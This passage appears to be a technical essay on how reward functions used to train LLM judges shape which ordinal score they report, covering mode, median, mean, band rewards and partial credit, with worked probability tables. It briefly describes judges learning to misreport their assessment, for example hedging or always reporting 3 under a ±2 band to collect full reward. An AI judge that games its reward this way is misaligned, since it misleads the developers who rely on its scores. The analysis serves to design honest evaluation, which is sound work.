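# Which reward functions make a trained judge report its honest ordinal assessment

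## Ordinal judgments, labels and what counts as an honest report

A language-model judge is a language model that grades work, usually text that another model wrote. It reads the task, the answer and a rubric (a written list of what a good answer should contain), then outputs a score on an ordered scale, often 1 to 5. Developers can prompt a general-purpose model to do this or train one for the job by reinforcement learning. During training, the model grades an example, and a program compares its score with a reference score to compute a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the model to increase this reward. Many of these rewards give full marks for matching the reference and part marks for coming close.

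When the evidence leaves several scores plausible, the rule for awarding part marks determines which score earns the most on average, and that may not be the score best supported by the evidence. "Honest score" has at least three reasonable meanings, so we need to specify which one we mean before asking which reward functions give the honest score the highest average reward.

### Where judges work

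*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers use judges throughout a model's development, to supply rewards during training, check outputs when the model runs, and grade it on benchmarks at the end. A judge's habits have the widest effect during training. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) had a judge rate responses using the prompt and a weighted rubric, then used the ratings as the reward for training a small model to answer medical and scientific questions. When the rubric was kept fixed and the judge was varied, the trained model's score on a medical benchmark ranged from 0.296 to 0.339 across five judges, while the untrained model scored 0.257. The spread between judges was about as large as the gain from training with the worst of them.

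Similar set-ups exist well outside text. *EQPO* (2025) adds a judge's 1–5 score for reasoning quality to the reward of a clinical model. *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (2026) evaluates models that predict what happens when a robot acts. Its judge is trained on 1,297 annotated examples to give four separate 1–5 scores, including one for physical consistency. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) trains a rubric judge with reinforcement learning and then uses it to provide most of the reward for a research agent, so whatever the judge learned about reporting from its own reward carries over to the agent.

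### What makes a scale ordinal

On an ordinal scale from 1 to 5, only the order of the numbers has meaning. A 4 is better than a 3 and a 3 is better than a 2, but the two steps may not be the same size. On a medical rubric, for example, an answer might get a 4 instead of a 5 because it lacks a reference, while the step from 1 to 2 might separate a dangerous answer from a merely useless one.

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) gave the standard test for whether a statistic suits an ordinal scale. An ordinal scale keeps its meaning under any relabelling that preserves order, so a statistic suits it only if the statistic's comparisons also stay the same. Suppose three raters give answer A the scores 3, 3 and 3, and answer B the scores 1, 2 and 5. A has the higher mean, 3 against 2.67. If the top grade is relabelled from 5 to 10, each rater's ordering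 stays the same, but B's mean rises to 4.33, above A's. The medians remain 3 and 2.

Stevens granted that means of ordinal data often lead to fruitful results, and he said their error depends on how unequal the intervals are. The same allowance seems fair for rewards, provided the assumption about intervals is visible. The judge in *Evaluating the Expressive Appropriateness of Speech in Rich Contexts* (2026), which grades how well a speaking voice fits its situation, receives a reward that shrinks exponentially as the gap between its score and the reference score grows. Such a formula needs numerical distances that the rubric does not supply, so the designer supplies them, usually by assuming that every step counts the same.

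A reward can avoid distances altogether. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one version of their judge to score single answers from 0 to 10 using only data on which of two answers was better. The judge earned 1 if its two scores came out in the right order and 0 otherwise. This fully respects the ordinal scale, but any order-preserving relabelling of the scores would earn the same reward. The reward therefore doesn't determine what a 7 means, whereas one that compares a score with a reference does.

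### The training loop

When a judge is trained on reference scores, or labels, it grades the same answer several times. The gradings differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. A program extracts the score from each grading, compares it with the label and computes a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make higher-reward gradings more likely and lower-reward ones less likely, and the process repeats with the next answer.

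*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains its judge's quick mode, which skips the written reasoning, to reproduce the scores of its full mode. An exact match earns 2, a score one point off earns 1, and anything further away earns 0. If the label is 4 and five samples come out as 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5, they earn 0, 1, 2, 2 and 1, an average of 1.2. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each sample's reward with the group average. The two 4s earn more than the average, so they become more likely. The 3 and the 5 earn slightly less than the average and become slightly less likely, while the 2 is reduced the most.

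*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a more elaborate scheme for a judge that scores two answers at once on a 1–10 scale. Most of the reward depends on ranking the answers correctly. Another component gives 1.0 if both scores are exact, 0.6 if the ranking is right and the two errors add up to no more than 2 points, and 0 otherwise. The training labels came from GPT-4, so "correct" means agreeing with GPT-4. Other projects use labels from human annotators, who disagree among themselves.

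This cycle uses only a score and a label, and never measures what the judge's evidence supported. A judge that weighed the evidence well but drew an unlucky label receives less reward than one that guessed the label correctly.

### Belief and report

It helps to keep two things apart. The belief is the set of probabilities that the judge's evidence supports for each possible label. The report is what the judge outputs and earns its reward for. Take an answer that meets nearly all of its rubric but leaves out a warning, where the rubric is vague about how much warnings matter. A reasonable belief about the label might be:

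| Label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 10% | 20% | 25% | 40% |

A single score has to summarize the judge's whole assessment. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes that assessment as a probability distribution over scores, and attributes some of the inconsistencies between judges' scores and their comparisons to keeping only the most likely score.

"Belief" is a technical term here and implies nothing about an inner life. It is also hard to observe. One possible measure is the set of probabilities that the model assigns to the digits 1 to 5 when it writes its score, which Liu and colleagues use to recover a distribution over ratings. These probabilities depend on what the model has just written. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared judges that explained themselves before scoring with judges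 that scored straight away. For GPT-4o grading single answers on one benchmark, the average standard deviation of the score distribution, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. Wang, Zhang and Choi think the model commits to one line of argument and loses its initial uncertainty. If they are right, the digit probabilities after an explanation reflect the model's belief given that particular argument, and their distribution can be much narrower than the evidence supports.

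A report can match the judge's belief and still be wrong. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Murphy (1993) distinguished consistency, the match between a forecaster's judgment and the forecast, from quality, the match between the forecast and the weather. He distinguished both from the forecast's value to the people who use it. A judge's honesty is consistency in this sense, so a judge can report honestly or dishonestly however good its evidence is.

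### Three meanings of an honest report

An honest judge with the belief in the table could report the most likely score, the mode, which is 5. It could instead report an agreed summary of the distribution, such as the median or the mean. The median is 4, since the probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 add up to only 35 percent and adding the probability of 4 takes the total past half. The mean is 3.85, if the steps between scores are treated as equal. The most demanding option is to report the whole distribution, all five probabilities.

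None of these is the only honest report, and people who ask for "a score" have usually not said which they want. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) shows why this matters by simulating a volatile asset price and three forecasters. The expert knew the process that generated the data and always reported the correct mean. The other two ignored the data, with the optimist always predicting 5 and the pessimist always predicting 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist narrowly beat the expert on average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, and the optimist won on another common measure, which divides the error by the forecast. The expert reported the mean honestly, but those measures reward other reports, such as the median in the case of absolute error.

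Gneiting concludes that anyone asking for a single number must either disclose the scoring formula in advance or name the summary they want and use a formula that suits it. A trained judge in effect learns the formula from its rewards over thousands of examples, but the people training it often don't state what its score should mean. Unless they do, we can't say whether a reward is good at producing honest scores. For example, a reward that makes 4 the best report for the belief above succeeds if the score should be the median and fails if it should be the mode.

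The best way to summarize a judge's score distribution depends on the use. When Wang and colleagues used judges to pick the better of two answers, the mean did better than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons, partly because the mode produces more ties. Where human raters differ and the differences matter, a single number may not be enough, so *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) aligns judges with the whole distribution of human ratings. *JudgeMoE* (2026) recommends that published results state at least the score range, how the score was extracted, and whether an average came from the model's probabilities or from the scores it wrote out.

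### Four ways a report can go wrong

Hedging here means reporting a score other than the most likely one because it earns more on average. The 2-1-0 reward from *FairJudge* encourages hedging under the belief in the table. Reporting 5 earns 2 × 0.40 + 1 × 0.25 = 1.05 on average, while reporting 4 earns 2 × 0.25 + 1 × (0.20 + 0.40) = 1.10, because a 4 earns partial credit from both neighbouring scores. Training responds even to a difference this small. Forecasters use the word more broadly. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, Jolliffe and Stephenson call any forecast that differs from the forecaster's true belief a hedge, including one that is too bold.

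Collapse on one item means that the judge gives a particular answer the same score every time, although its belief is spread over several scores. Suppose the judge considers 5 the most likely score, with a probability of 40 percent. If the reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, its best report is always 5. Someone who sees it grade the answer 5 a hundred times might conclude that it is certain. If the score is meant to be the mode of the judge's belief, each of those reports is honest, but there is no variation between samples that might have revealed the judge's uncertainty.

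Concentration across items is a fault of the whole set of scores. If a hundred answers have labels spread evenly, twenty at each of five scores, a judge that only outputs 3 or 4 has this fault. It need not have collapsed on any single answer, since it may waver between 3 and 4 on all of them. Conversely, a judge can give each answer the same score every time it judges it and still use the full scale across answers.

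General-purpose models given a grading prompt, with no training as judges, can also bunch their scores, so a label-matching reward can't be the only cause. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), judges built on Qwen models put most of their scores for mathematical solutions near 10 out of 10, while judges built on GPT-OSS models used a broad part of the range. One judge in *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) gave so many 0s and 9s that half of the pairs it scored were tied, though it almost never produced a tie when asked to rank the same items. Ties are a problem if the scores serve as a reward, because *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a judge that gives every answer in a group the same score contributes no ranking among them.

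Bunching is not universal either. *JudgeSense* (2026) checked 25 judges on a five-point task and found that 13 used all five scores and the other 12 used four. Labels sometimes bunch too. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), more than 85 percent of the human ratings on a 1–5 scale were 1s or 5s. A judge that avoided the middle of that scale would be imitating its labels well, so bunching in a judge's scores has to be measured against bunching in its labels.

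The fourth failure, misreported uncertainty, can only arise when the judge reports probabilities. Suppose the evidence makes it 70 percent likely that an answer deserves at least a 4, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the reported probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The average penalty is 0.42 for reporting 70 percent and 0.30 for reporting 100 percent, so the judge does better by claiming certainty. Jolliffe and Stephenson use this linear score as their example of an improper one. Squaring the difference makes the honest report better, because its average penalty falls to 0.21 while the overconfident report's stays at 0.30. Gneiting and Raftery (2004) call a rule strictly proper if reporting the forecaster's own distribution is the only way to get the best average score under that distribution.

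### What "incentive" means here

Words such as "honest", "hedging" and "temptation" come from work on human forecasters, who can know one thing and say another. In a training loop, an incentive means only that some outputs receive more reward on average and therefore become more likely. A judge can end up reporting 4 where its evidence favours 5 because 4s received more reward during training, without working out that 5 is likelier and deciding to conceal it. Whether a given model does conceal its assessment in this way cannot be determined from the rewards alone.

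Knowing that a reward makes honest reporting optimal is also not enough to predict how a trained model will report. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained language models to forecast yes-or-no events under five proper scoring rules, all of which make the honest probability the best report. The resulting forecasters still differed in how they used probabilities and in how well those probabilities matched the frequency of events. The model trained with the logarithmic rule had the lowest calibration error, and the one trained with the squared-error rule was best at distinguishing events that happened from events that did not.

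## How a reward function determines the best single score

A reward function for single scores is a table whose entry R(r, y) is the reward for reporting score r when the label is y. On a 1–5 scale, the table has a row for each score the judge could report and a column for each possible label. An exact-match reward has 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else.

The judge has to report before the label is known, so what matters is the average of each row, weighted by p(y), the probability that the evidence supports for label y. The average reward for reporting r is

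p(1)R(r, 1) + p(2)R(r, 2) + p(3)R(r, 3) + p(4)R(r, 4) + p(5)R(r, 5)

and the best report is the r that makes this sum largest. Borgwardt and Frongillo (2017), in *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation*, describe the same calculation as a contract: a buyer of information announces the payments, an agent answers, and the outcome then settles the amount. In their example the buyer pays 1 for correctly naming tomorrow's weather as sun, rain or snow.

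Gneiting notes that multiplying every entry in a reward table by the same positive number, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, doesn't change the best report. The best report under a reward of 1 − |r − y|/4 is therefore the one with the smallest average error |r − y|.

### Mode, median and mean

With exact match, every term in the sum is zero except the one where y = r, so the average reward for reporting r is p(r). The best report is the most likely label, the mode.

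When the penalty is the absolute error |r − y|, raising the report from r to r + 1 increases the error by 1 if the label y is r or lower, and decreases it by 1 if the label is higher. The average error therefore changes by P(y ≤ r) − P(y > r), which is negative as long as less than half of the probability lies at r or below. Each step up reduces the average error until the report reaches the median, the lowest score with at least half of the probability at or below it.

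For squared error, let m be the mean of the judge's belief and write r − y as (r − m) + (m − y). Squaring this and averaging over y gives (r − m)² plus the variance of the belief, because the cross term averages to zero. The judge's report r affects only the first term, so the best report is the whole number nearest the mean.

### A split belief

Suppose a task asks for a solution by a particular method, and the answer reaches the right result by a different one. Some graders would treat this as a failure and give it a 1. Others would grade the result and give it a 4 or a 5. A judge that can't tell which kind of grader supplied the label might have the belief p = (0.34, 0.08, 0.06, 0.21, 0.31). The averages for each report are:

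| Report | Average exact-match reward | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 2.07 | 7.17 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 1.75 | 4.03 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 1.59 | 2.89 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 1.55 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 1.93 | 6.61 |

For example, the expected absolute error for a report of 4 is 3 × 0.34 + 2 × 0.08 + 1 × 0.06 + 0 × 0.21 + 1 × 0.31 = 1.55.

For the same evidence, the best report is 1 under exact match, 4 under absolute error, and 3 under squared error. The shortcuts give the same answers. The most probable score is 1, the cumulative probability first passes one half at 4 (it is 0.48 at 3 and 0.69 at 4), and the mean is 3.07, which rounds to 3.

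Under exact match, the judge reports 1, even though the label is more likely than not to be a 4 or a 5. Under squared error, it reports 3, the least likely label, because 3 is never more than two points from the true label. The three reports also differ in how sensitive they are to small changes in probability. If two percentage points of probability shift from 1 to 5, the mode jumps from 1 to 5, while the median stays at 4 and the rounded mean at 3.

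Researchers face the same choice when they compare a judge with a panel of people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether a model can replace human annotators. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the rest. It measures agreement by accuracy for categories and ranks, and by root mean squared error for continuous scores. The paper shows that the ideal judge reproduces the majority vote under accuracy and the average annotation under squared error. If a hundred annotators divided like the split belief, the ideal judge would give a 1 under accuracy and about a 3 under squared error.

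*REAL* (2026) contrasts the usual exact-match reward with a "regression-aware" one, which treats the score as a number, so that the size of an error counts. The regression-aware reward uses more of the information in the label. The two rewards can also have different best reports for the same belief, which complicates comparisons between judges trained on them. A test that measures numerical error favours the judge whose training reward had the same target as the test.

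### When the choice of reward makes no difference

When the judge's belief is (0.05, 0.20, 0.50, 0.20, 0.05), which has a single peak at 3 and is symmetric around it, all three rewards make 3 the best report. Under exact match, a 3 earns 0.50 on average, while a 2 or a 4 earns 0.20. A 3 has an average absolute error of 0.6 and an average squared error of 0.8, compared with 1.1 and 1.8 for a 2 or a 4. A 1 or a 5 does even worse on every measure.

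The agreement extends to any reward that depends only on the size of the error and never increases as the error grows. Such a reward is a sum of simpler rewards: one for an error of at most 0, another for an error of at most 1, and so on. The judge is most likely to earn each of these by reporting the centre of the belief, because a window of any width covers the most probability when it is centred there. Gneiting attributes a similar result for continuous quantities to the economist Granger, who published it in 1969.

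A belief that peaks near an end of the scale tends to be asymmetric because it has less room to spread on one side. For example, the belief about the answer with the missing warning has a single peak at 5, but its median and rounded mean are 4. The differences between rewards appear on very good answers, very bad ones and those that divide graders, so a developer who compares rewards only on middling, uncontroversial answers could easily conclude that the choice doesn't matter.

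The mode, median and mean also differ less when the judge puts most of its probability on one label. A label with more than half of the probability is both the mode and the median, though the mean can still lie elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that the mean is often close to the mode when judges reason before scoring. That agreement is less reassuring if the reasoning makes the judge appear more certain than the evidence justifies.

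### Changing the spacing or the weights

The proof for absolute error used steps of equal size. An ordinal scale doesn't guarantee these, so the designer of the reward has to choose a spacing, but the choice doesn't change the best report. If the step from r to r + 1 counts as d instead of 1, the change in average error becomes d × [P(y ≤ r) − P(y > r)]. The sign is the same for every positive d, so the judge should stop at the same score. Gneiting gives the general result that the median is still the best report when the penalty is the distance between the report and the outcome on any increasing rescaling of the scale.

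Under squared error, by contrast, changing the numeric value of a score can change the best report. If the designer changes only the value of a 5, from 5 points to 7, the mean of the split belief rises from 3.07 to 3.69 and the best report moves from 3 to 4. Stevens's objection to averaging ordinal data therefore applies directly to this reward, because the mean is not defined until someone specifies how far apart the scores are.

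Weighting the errors can change even the median. Trainers might count errors more heavily on items with rare or important labels, and Gneiting proves that this has the same effect as multiplying the belief by those weights before summarizing it. Suppose each error counts double when the label is 1. In the split belief, the probability of 1 then counts as 0.68 out of a new total of 1.34. That is just over half, so the best report under absolute error drops from 4 to 1. The designer may have wanted only to make the judge pay attention to bad answers, but the reward now elicits the median of a belief that gives bad answers twice the odds the evidence supports.

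### How the reports divide the space of beliefs

A belief about five labels is a point in a four-dimensional space, since the fifth probability follows from the other four. With three labels, the space is a triangle whose corners are the beliefs that give one label probability 1. Each reward table divides this space into regions according to which report is best.

The beliefs under which a given score earns the highest average reward form a convex region, because the average reward is a weighted sum of the probabilities. If 4 beats every other score under two beliefs, it also beats them under any mixture of the two. The boundary between two regions is flat, and both scores earn the same average reward there. For squared error, the boundaries are parallel planes where the mean equals 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 or 4.5. For absolute error, they are the planes where the running total of probability equals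 one half at 1, 2, 3 or 4.

K possible reports divide the infinitely many possible beliefs into at most K regions, so different beliefs can lead to the same report. Under absolute error, a report of 4 could come from the split belief or from complete certainty that the label is 4. *TrustJudge* points out that taking the mode gives very different distributions the same score, and proposes using the unrounded mean, which retains more information. But an even split between 1 and 5 still has the same mean as certainty of 3. No reward for a single score can fix this, because the score doesn't contain the information needed to distinguish those beliefs.

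Lambert and Shoham (2009), in *Eliciting truthful answers to multiple-choice questions*, asked which multiple-choice questions allow payments that make the truthful answer best for the respondent. The respondent must choose exactly one of the listed answers about an uncertain event, and the payment depends on that answer and on what happens. They found necessary and sufficient conditions for such payments, and looked in more detail at questions whose answers are ordered.

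*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) generalizes their result and states it geometrically. A suitable reward function exists if and only if the regions form a power diagram. A power diagram has a weighted point, called a site, for each possible answer, and each belief belongs to the site with the smallest squared distance minus weight. Expanding the squared distance gives one part that depends only on the belief. This part is the same for all sites, so it can't affect which site has the smallest value. The rest is linear in the belief, as an average reward is. Conversely, given a reward table, half of each row can serve as the site for that row's answer, with a weight equal to the site's squared distance from the origin.

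Dividing the possible beliefs into convex regions, one for each score, does not guarantee that a reward function exists to match. Borgwardt and Frongillo show a division of the triangle of beliefs over three labels that no reward function can produce, even though flat boundaries separate its regions. They also provide a linear program that tests whether a matching reward function exists for any proposed division. A designer could therefore start with a rule for turning beliefs into scores and check whether any reward would train a judge to follow it.

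No reward based on one label can make a judge truthfully answer "sure" when its belief is concentrated and "unsure" when it is spread out, because the beliefs for which an answer is best form a convex set. If "sure" is a best answer both when the judge is certain of 1 and when it is certain of 5, it must also be a best answer for an even split between 1 and 5, which is as spread out as a belief on this scale can be. The same reasoning applies to the variance, which Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, give as a standard example of a quantity that can't be elicited directly. The variance can be calculated from two reports, the mean of the label and the mean of its square, or from a report of the whole distribution.

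Collecting a second label per item also helps. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) shows that the boundaries between regions no longer have to be flat when the payment depends on several independent observations. For example, half the squared difference between two independent labels equals the variance on average, so penalizing the judge's squared error against that number would elicit the variance.

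### Announcing the reward or naming the summary

Gneiting's first option for point forecasts is to announce the scoring function and let the forecaster work out the best report. The second is to name the summary to be reported and use a scoring function that is consistent for it, meaning that reporting this summary always achieves the best average score. His simulation of asset prices shows how much the first option can improve a forecaster's score. It included a forecaster who had the expert's knowledge and also knew the scoring function. When the scoring function was absolute error, this forecaster reported the median, which was a little under half of the mean, and scored 0.86, compared with the expert's 0.97.

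Without either kind of guidance, a number is hard to interpret. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who observed that people asked for their "best prediction" may give the mean, median, mode or some other point of their distribution.

A judge's prompt may describe one target score while its training reward favors another, and the measure used to test it afterwards may favor a third. If a judge learns to report medians and its developer then counts exact matches, it will match the label 21 percent of the time on items like the split belief. A judge with the same evidence that reported modes would match 34 percent of the time. This gap doesn't measure how well either judge weighs evidence.

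Two penalties that elicit the same summary may treat imperfect reports differently, as Hu and Kash emphasize. This matters for a judge restricted to whole scores, because it usually can't report its mean exactly. Economists use a penalty called QLIKE, y/r − log(y/r) − 1, which elicits the mean if every positive number is available as a report. When the mean is 1.45 and only whole scores are allowed, the best report is 1 under squared error and 2 under QLIKE. An instruction to report the mean therefore has to specify a rounding rule as well as the spacing between scores.

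### Whether a median or mean report is dishonest

A single score leaves out most of the judge's belief, so whether it is honest depends on what it is supposed to represent. For the split belief, absolute error and squared error train the judge to report 4 or 3, although its evidence makes 1 the most likely label. That may look dishonest to someone who comes from probability forecasting. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) recounts that Brier introduced his squared-error score in 1950 to stop dishonest forecasters from "playing" the system. Those forecasters reported probabilities, so a report was honest only if it equaled the forecaster's belief.

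If the instructions ask for the median, a report of 4 means that the label has at least an even chance of being 4 or higher and at least an even chance of being 4 or lower. Under the split belief, these probabilities are 52 and 69 percent, so the report is true. A report of 1 would be false, because the chance that the label is 1 or lower is only 34 percent. If the instructions ask for the rounded mean on an equally spaced scale, a report of 3 is true and reports of 1 and 4 are false. A median or mean reward is therefore not dishonest when the instructions ask for that statistic, because they require the judge to hedge.

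A reward function can train a judge to misreport its assessment when the reward doesn't match the prompt. For example, a judge's evidence might make 1 the most likely score but put the median at 4. If the prompt asks for the most likely score and the reward is absolute error, training pushes the judge to answer 4. Exact match causes the opposite error when the prompt asks for the median, because it trains the judge to answer 1. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) requires a scoring function to encourage truthful forecasts, and defines this in relation to a specified summary. Whether absolute error or exact match rewards honest reporting therefore depends on which summary the prompt requests.

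Readers may take a 4 to mean "this answer most likely deserves a 4", whatever the prompt asked for. That is an argument for reporting the mode, but the remedy is to tell readers what the number means. They can misread a mode just as badly, since they can't tell from a 1 alone that the chance of a higher label was 66 percent on the judge's evidence. It is harder to name the summary when rewards give partial credit up to a fixed distance from the true label and none beyond it, because the best report might not be the mode, the median or the rounded mean.

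## Thresholded partial credit and the incentive to hedge

Many rewards for judges are thresholded, meaning they drop to zero once the error passes a fixed size. If the label is 5 and the cutoff is one point, reports of 3 and 1 both get zero reward. Numerical rewards, such as the regression-aware reward in *REAL*, always take the size of the error into account.

Thresholded partial-credit rewards commonly take three forms. A band reward gives 1 for any report within a fixed distance of the label. Stepped partial credit gives 1 for an exact match, a smaller amount *a* for a one-point miss, and 0 for anything worse. Linear decay subtracts a fixed amount for each point of error until the reward reaches 0, for example 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0.

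The split belief from the previous section, p = (0.34, 0.08, 0.06, 0.21, 0.31), separates these shapes well. The average rewards are:

| Report | ±1 band | ±2 band | Half credit for a one-point miss | Linear decay, zero at 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.380 | 0.413 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.280 | 0.417 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.205 | 0.470 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.395 | 0.483 |
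| 5 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.415 | 0.470 |

For a report of 4, the ±1 band gives a reward of 1 whenever the label is 3, 4 or 5, so the average reward is 0.06 + 0.21 + 0.31 = 0.58. With half credit for labels 3 and 5, the average is 0.21 + 0.5 × (0.06 + 0.31) = 0.395.

The best report is 4 under the ±1 band, 3 under the ±2 band, 5 under half credit and 4 under linear decay, compared with 1 under exact match. The 5 is the only one that is not the mode (1), the median (4) or the rounded mean (3) of this belief.

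### The most probable window

A band reward is 1 when the label falls inside a fixed-width window centred on the report and 0 otherwise, so the best report is the centre of the window that holds the most probability. Statisticians call that window the modal interval. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, note that the interval's midpoint is what a report should be under a loss of 1 when the report misses the outcome by more than a fixed distance and 0 otherwise. This loss is 1 minus the band reward.

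Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, show that the modal interval has only one consistent scoring function, apart from rescaling and shifting, which never affect the best report. They credit Lambert and Shoham with proving that, for outcomes numbered 1 to n, no scoring function elicits a range just wide enough to contain the outcome with a set probability, such as 80 percent, which many people would find a more natural request. A trainer can therefore reward the judge for placing a window of fixed width well, but not for finding the width that matches a set probability.

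Under the band reward, the judge's best report is honest if the prompt asks for the score most likely to be within one point of the label. For the split belief, that score is 4, which has a 58 percent chance of being that close. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2015) calls this probability the modal mass and shows that it equals 1 minus the lowest achievable average loss. The modal mass is therefore reflected in the judge's average reward, but not in its report.

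The centre of the best window can also jump. If six percentage points of probability move from 5 to 1 in the split belief, the window around 2 holds 54 percent and the window around 4 holds 52 percent, so the best report goes straight from 4 to 2, while the median moves only from 4 to 3.

Dearborn and Frongillo illustrate how hard such near-ties are to resolve from data. They drew 10,000 samples from a continuous distribution with two peaks of almost equal height and looked for the window that contained the most samples, repeating this 1,000 times for each of several window widths. For each of the four narrowest widths, the result was closer to the correct peak in only 424 to 447 of the 1,000 trials. A judge that learns from sampled labels faces a similar difficulty when two windows are nearly tied, so its reports on those items may depend on which labels it happened to see.

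On a five-point scale, trainers who want the mode can use exact match instead of a window. Exact match is not an option when labels are continuous. Dearborn and Frongillo cite a 2014 proof by Heinrich that no scoring function elicits the mode of a continuous quantity in general, and *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021) extends this result to densities with a single peak. For labels with decimals, trainers usually use a narrow band instead.

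### When stepped credit moves the report

Stepped credit is a mixture of two rewards: exact match with weight 1 − a, and a ±1 band with weight a. An exact match earns both parts, and a one-point miss earns only the second. The average reward for reporting r is therefore

(1 − a) p(r) + a [p(r − 1) + p(r) + p(r + 1)]

where labels off the end of the scale have probability zero.

Let m be the most likely label, and suppose the judge considers reporting m + 1 instead. The two windows share the labels m and m + 1. Moving up gains the label m + 2 and loses the label m − 1. The higher report therefore earns more when

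(1 − a) [p(m) − p(m + 1)] < a [p(m + 2) − p(m − 1)]

The left side is what the judge loses in exact matches, and the right side is what it gains in near misses. If m + 2 is no more likely than m − 1, the right side is zero or negative, so the judge has no reason to move up, whatever the value of a. Likewise, it has no reason to move down if m − 2 is no more likely than m + 1.

For the answer that leaves out a warning, the judge's belief is (0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40). Reporting 4 instead of 5 lowers the probability of an exact match by 0.15 and raises the probability of being within one point by 0.20. This increases the expected reward when 0.15(1 − a) < 0.20a, or a > 3/7 (about 0.43). Half credit is therefore enough to make the judge hedge, while with credit of 0.4 the best report is still 5.

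The best report doesn't have to be next to the mode. To choose between two scores further apart, the judge compares both the probability of each score and the total probability of the window around it. In the split belief, 5 is 0.03 less likely than 1, but its window has 0.10 more probability, so 5 becomes a better report than 1 once a exceeds 0.23. Once a exceeds 0.625, 4 becomes better than 5. As a rises from 0 to 1, the best report moves from 1 to 5 to 4, although the evidence hasn't changed.

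Suppose the most likely label, m, has probability p(m) and the remaining probability is placed as unfavourably as possible. If it is all on m + 1, reporting m beats reporting m + 1 when p(m) is above one half. If it is all on m + 2, reporting m beats reporting m + 1 when p(m) is above a. The mode is therefore the best report whenever its probability is above both one half and a. With half credit or less, this covers every label with more than half of the probability. With a = 0.8, it does not. A judge that is 70 percent sure of a 5 and otherwise expects a 3 earns an average of 0.70 by reporting 5 and 0.80 by reporting 4, even though it gives 4 no probability.

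A reward that decays linearly to zero at c points is an equal mixture of the band rewards for ±0, ±1 and so on up to ±(c − 1). Raising the report by one point increases the expected reward when the c labels just above the current report hold more probability than the c labels at or just below it. With no cutoff, this is the rule for finding the median. With a cutoff, only nearby probability affects the comparison, so a belief with two peaks can have a local optimum at each. Half credit for a one-point miss is the case c = 2, so the best report for the split belief is at the upper peak and does not reflect the 34 percent probability at 1.

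### Scores at the ends of the scale

Under a ±1 band, a report of 1 earns the reward if the label is 1 or 2, and a report of 2 earns it if the label is 1, 2 or 3. So reporting 2 always does at least as well as reporting 1, and does better in expectation if the label has any chance of being 3. By the same argument, reporting 4 always does at least as well as reporting 5.

This holds however confident the judge is. Suppose it assigns a probability of 90 percent to 5 and 5 percent each to 4 and 3. Reporting 5 earns an expected reward of 0.95, while reporting 4 earns 1.00. Even a judge that is certain of a 5 gains nothing by reporting 5 instead of 4, because both reports earn 1. Brehmer and Gneiting's definition of intervals leads to the same result. It requires both endpoints to be possible outcomes, so on a five-point scale an interval that covers three labels can only be centred on 2, 3 or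 4.

A ±2 band on a five-point scale is worse. Every label lies within two points of 3, so a judge that always reports 3 earns full reward without reading anything. In general, with a band of ±k on a scale from 1 to n, the lowest k scores never earn more than k + 1, and the highest k never earn more than n − k. Once the band's 2k + 1 scores cover the whole scale, a constant score can earn full reward every time. A longer scale weakens the effect. On a 1–10 scale, a ±2 band removes the incentive to use 1, 2, 9 and 10 but keeps it for the six scores between them.

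Lowering a below 1 restores the end scores, but not on equal terms. Under stepped credit, 5 beats 4 when

(1 − a) [p(5) − p(4)] > a p(3)

The probability of 5 must therefore exceed the probability of 4 by more than some multiple of the probability of 3. That multiple is one third when a = 0.25, 1 when a = 0.5, and 3 when a = 0.75. With half credit, the judge should report 5 only if it is more likely than 4 and 3 combined. If credit instead falls linearly to zero at an error of three points, 5 must be more likely than 4, 3 and 2 combined.

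A middle score can earn partial credit from neighboring labels on both sides, while an end score has a neighbor on only one. With half credit, a judge that has no evidence and considers all five labels equally likely earns 0.3 on average by reporting 1 or 5, and 0.4 by reporting 2, 3 or 4. Under exact match, it would earn 0.2 for any label. Some incentive to avoid the end scores therefore remains at every positive a, though a judge that is certain of a 5 now earns strictly more by reporting it than by reporting any other score.

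### A tolerance for image quality

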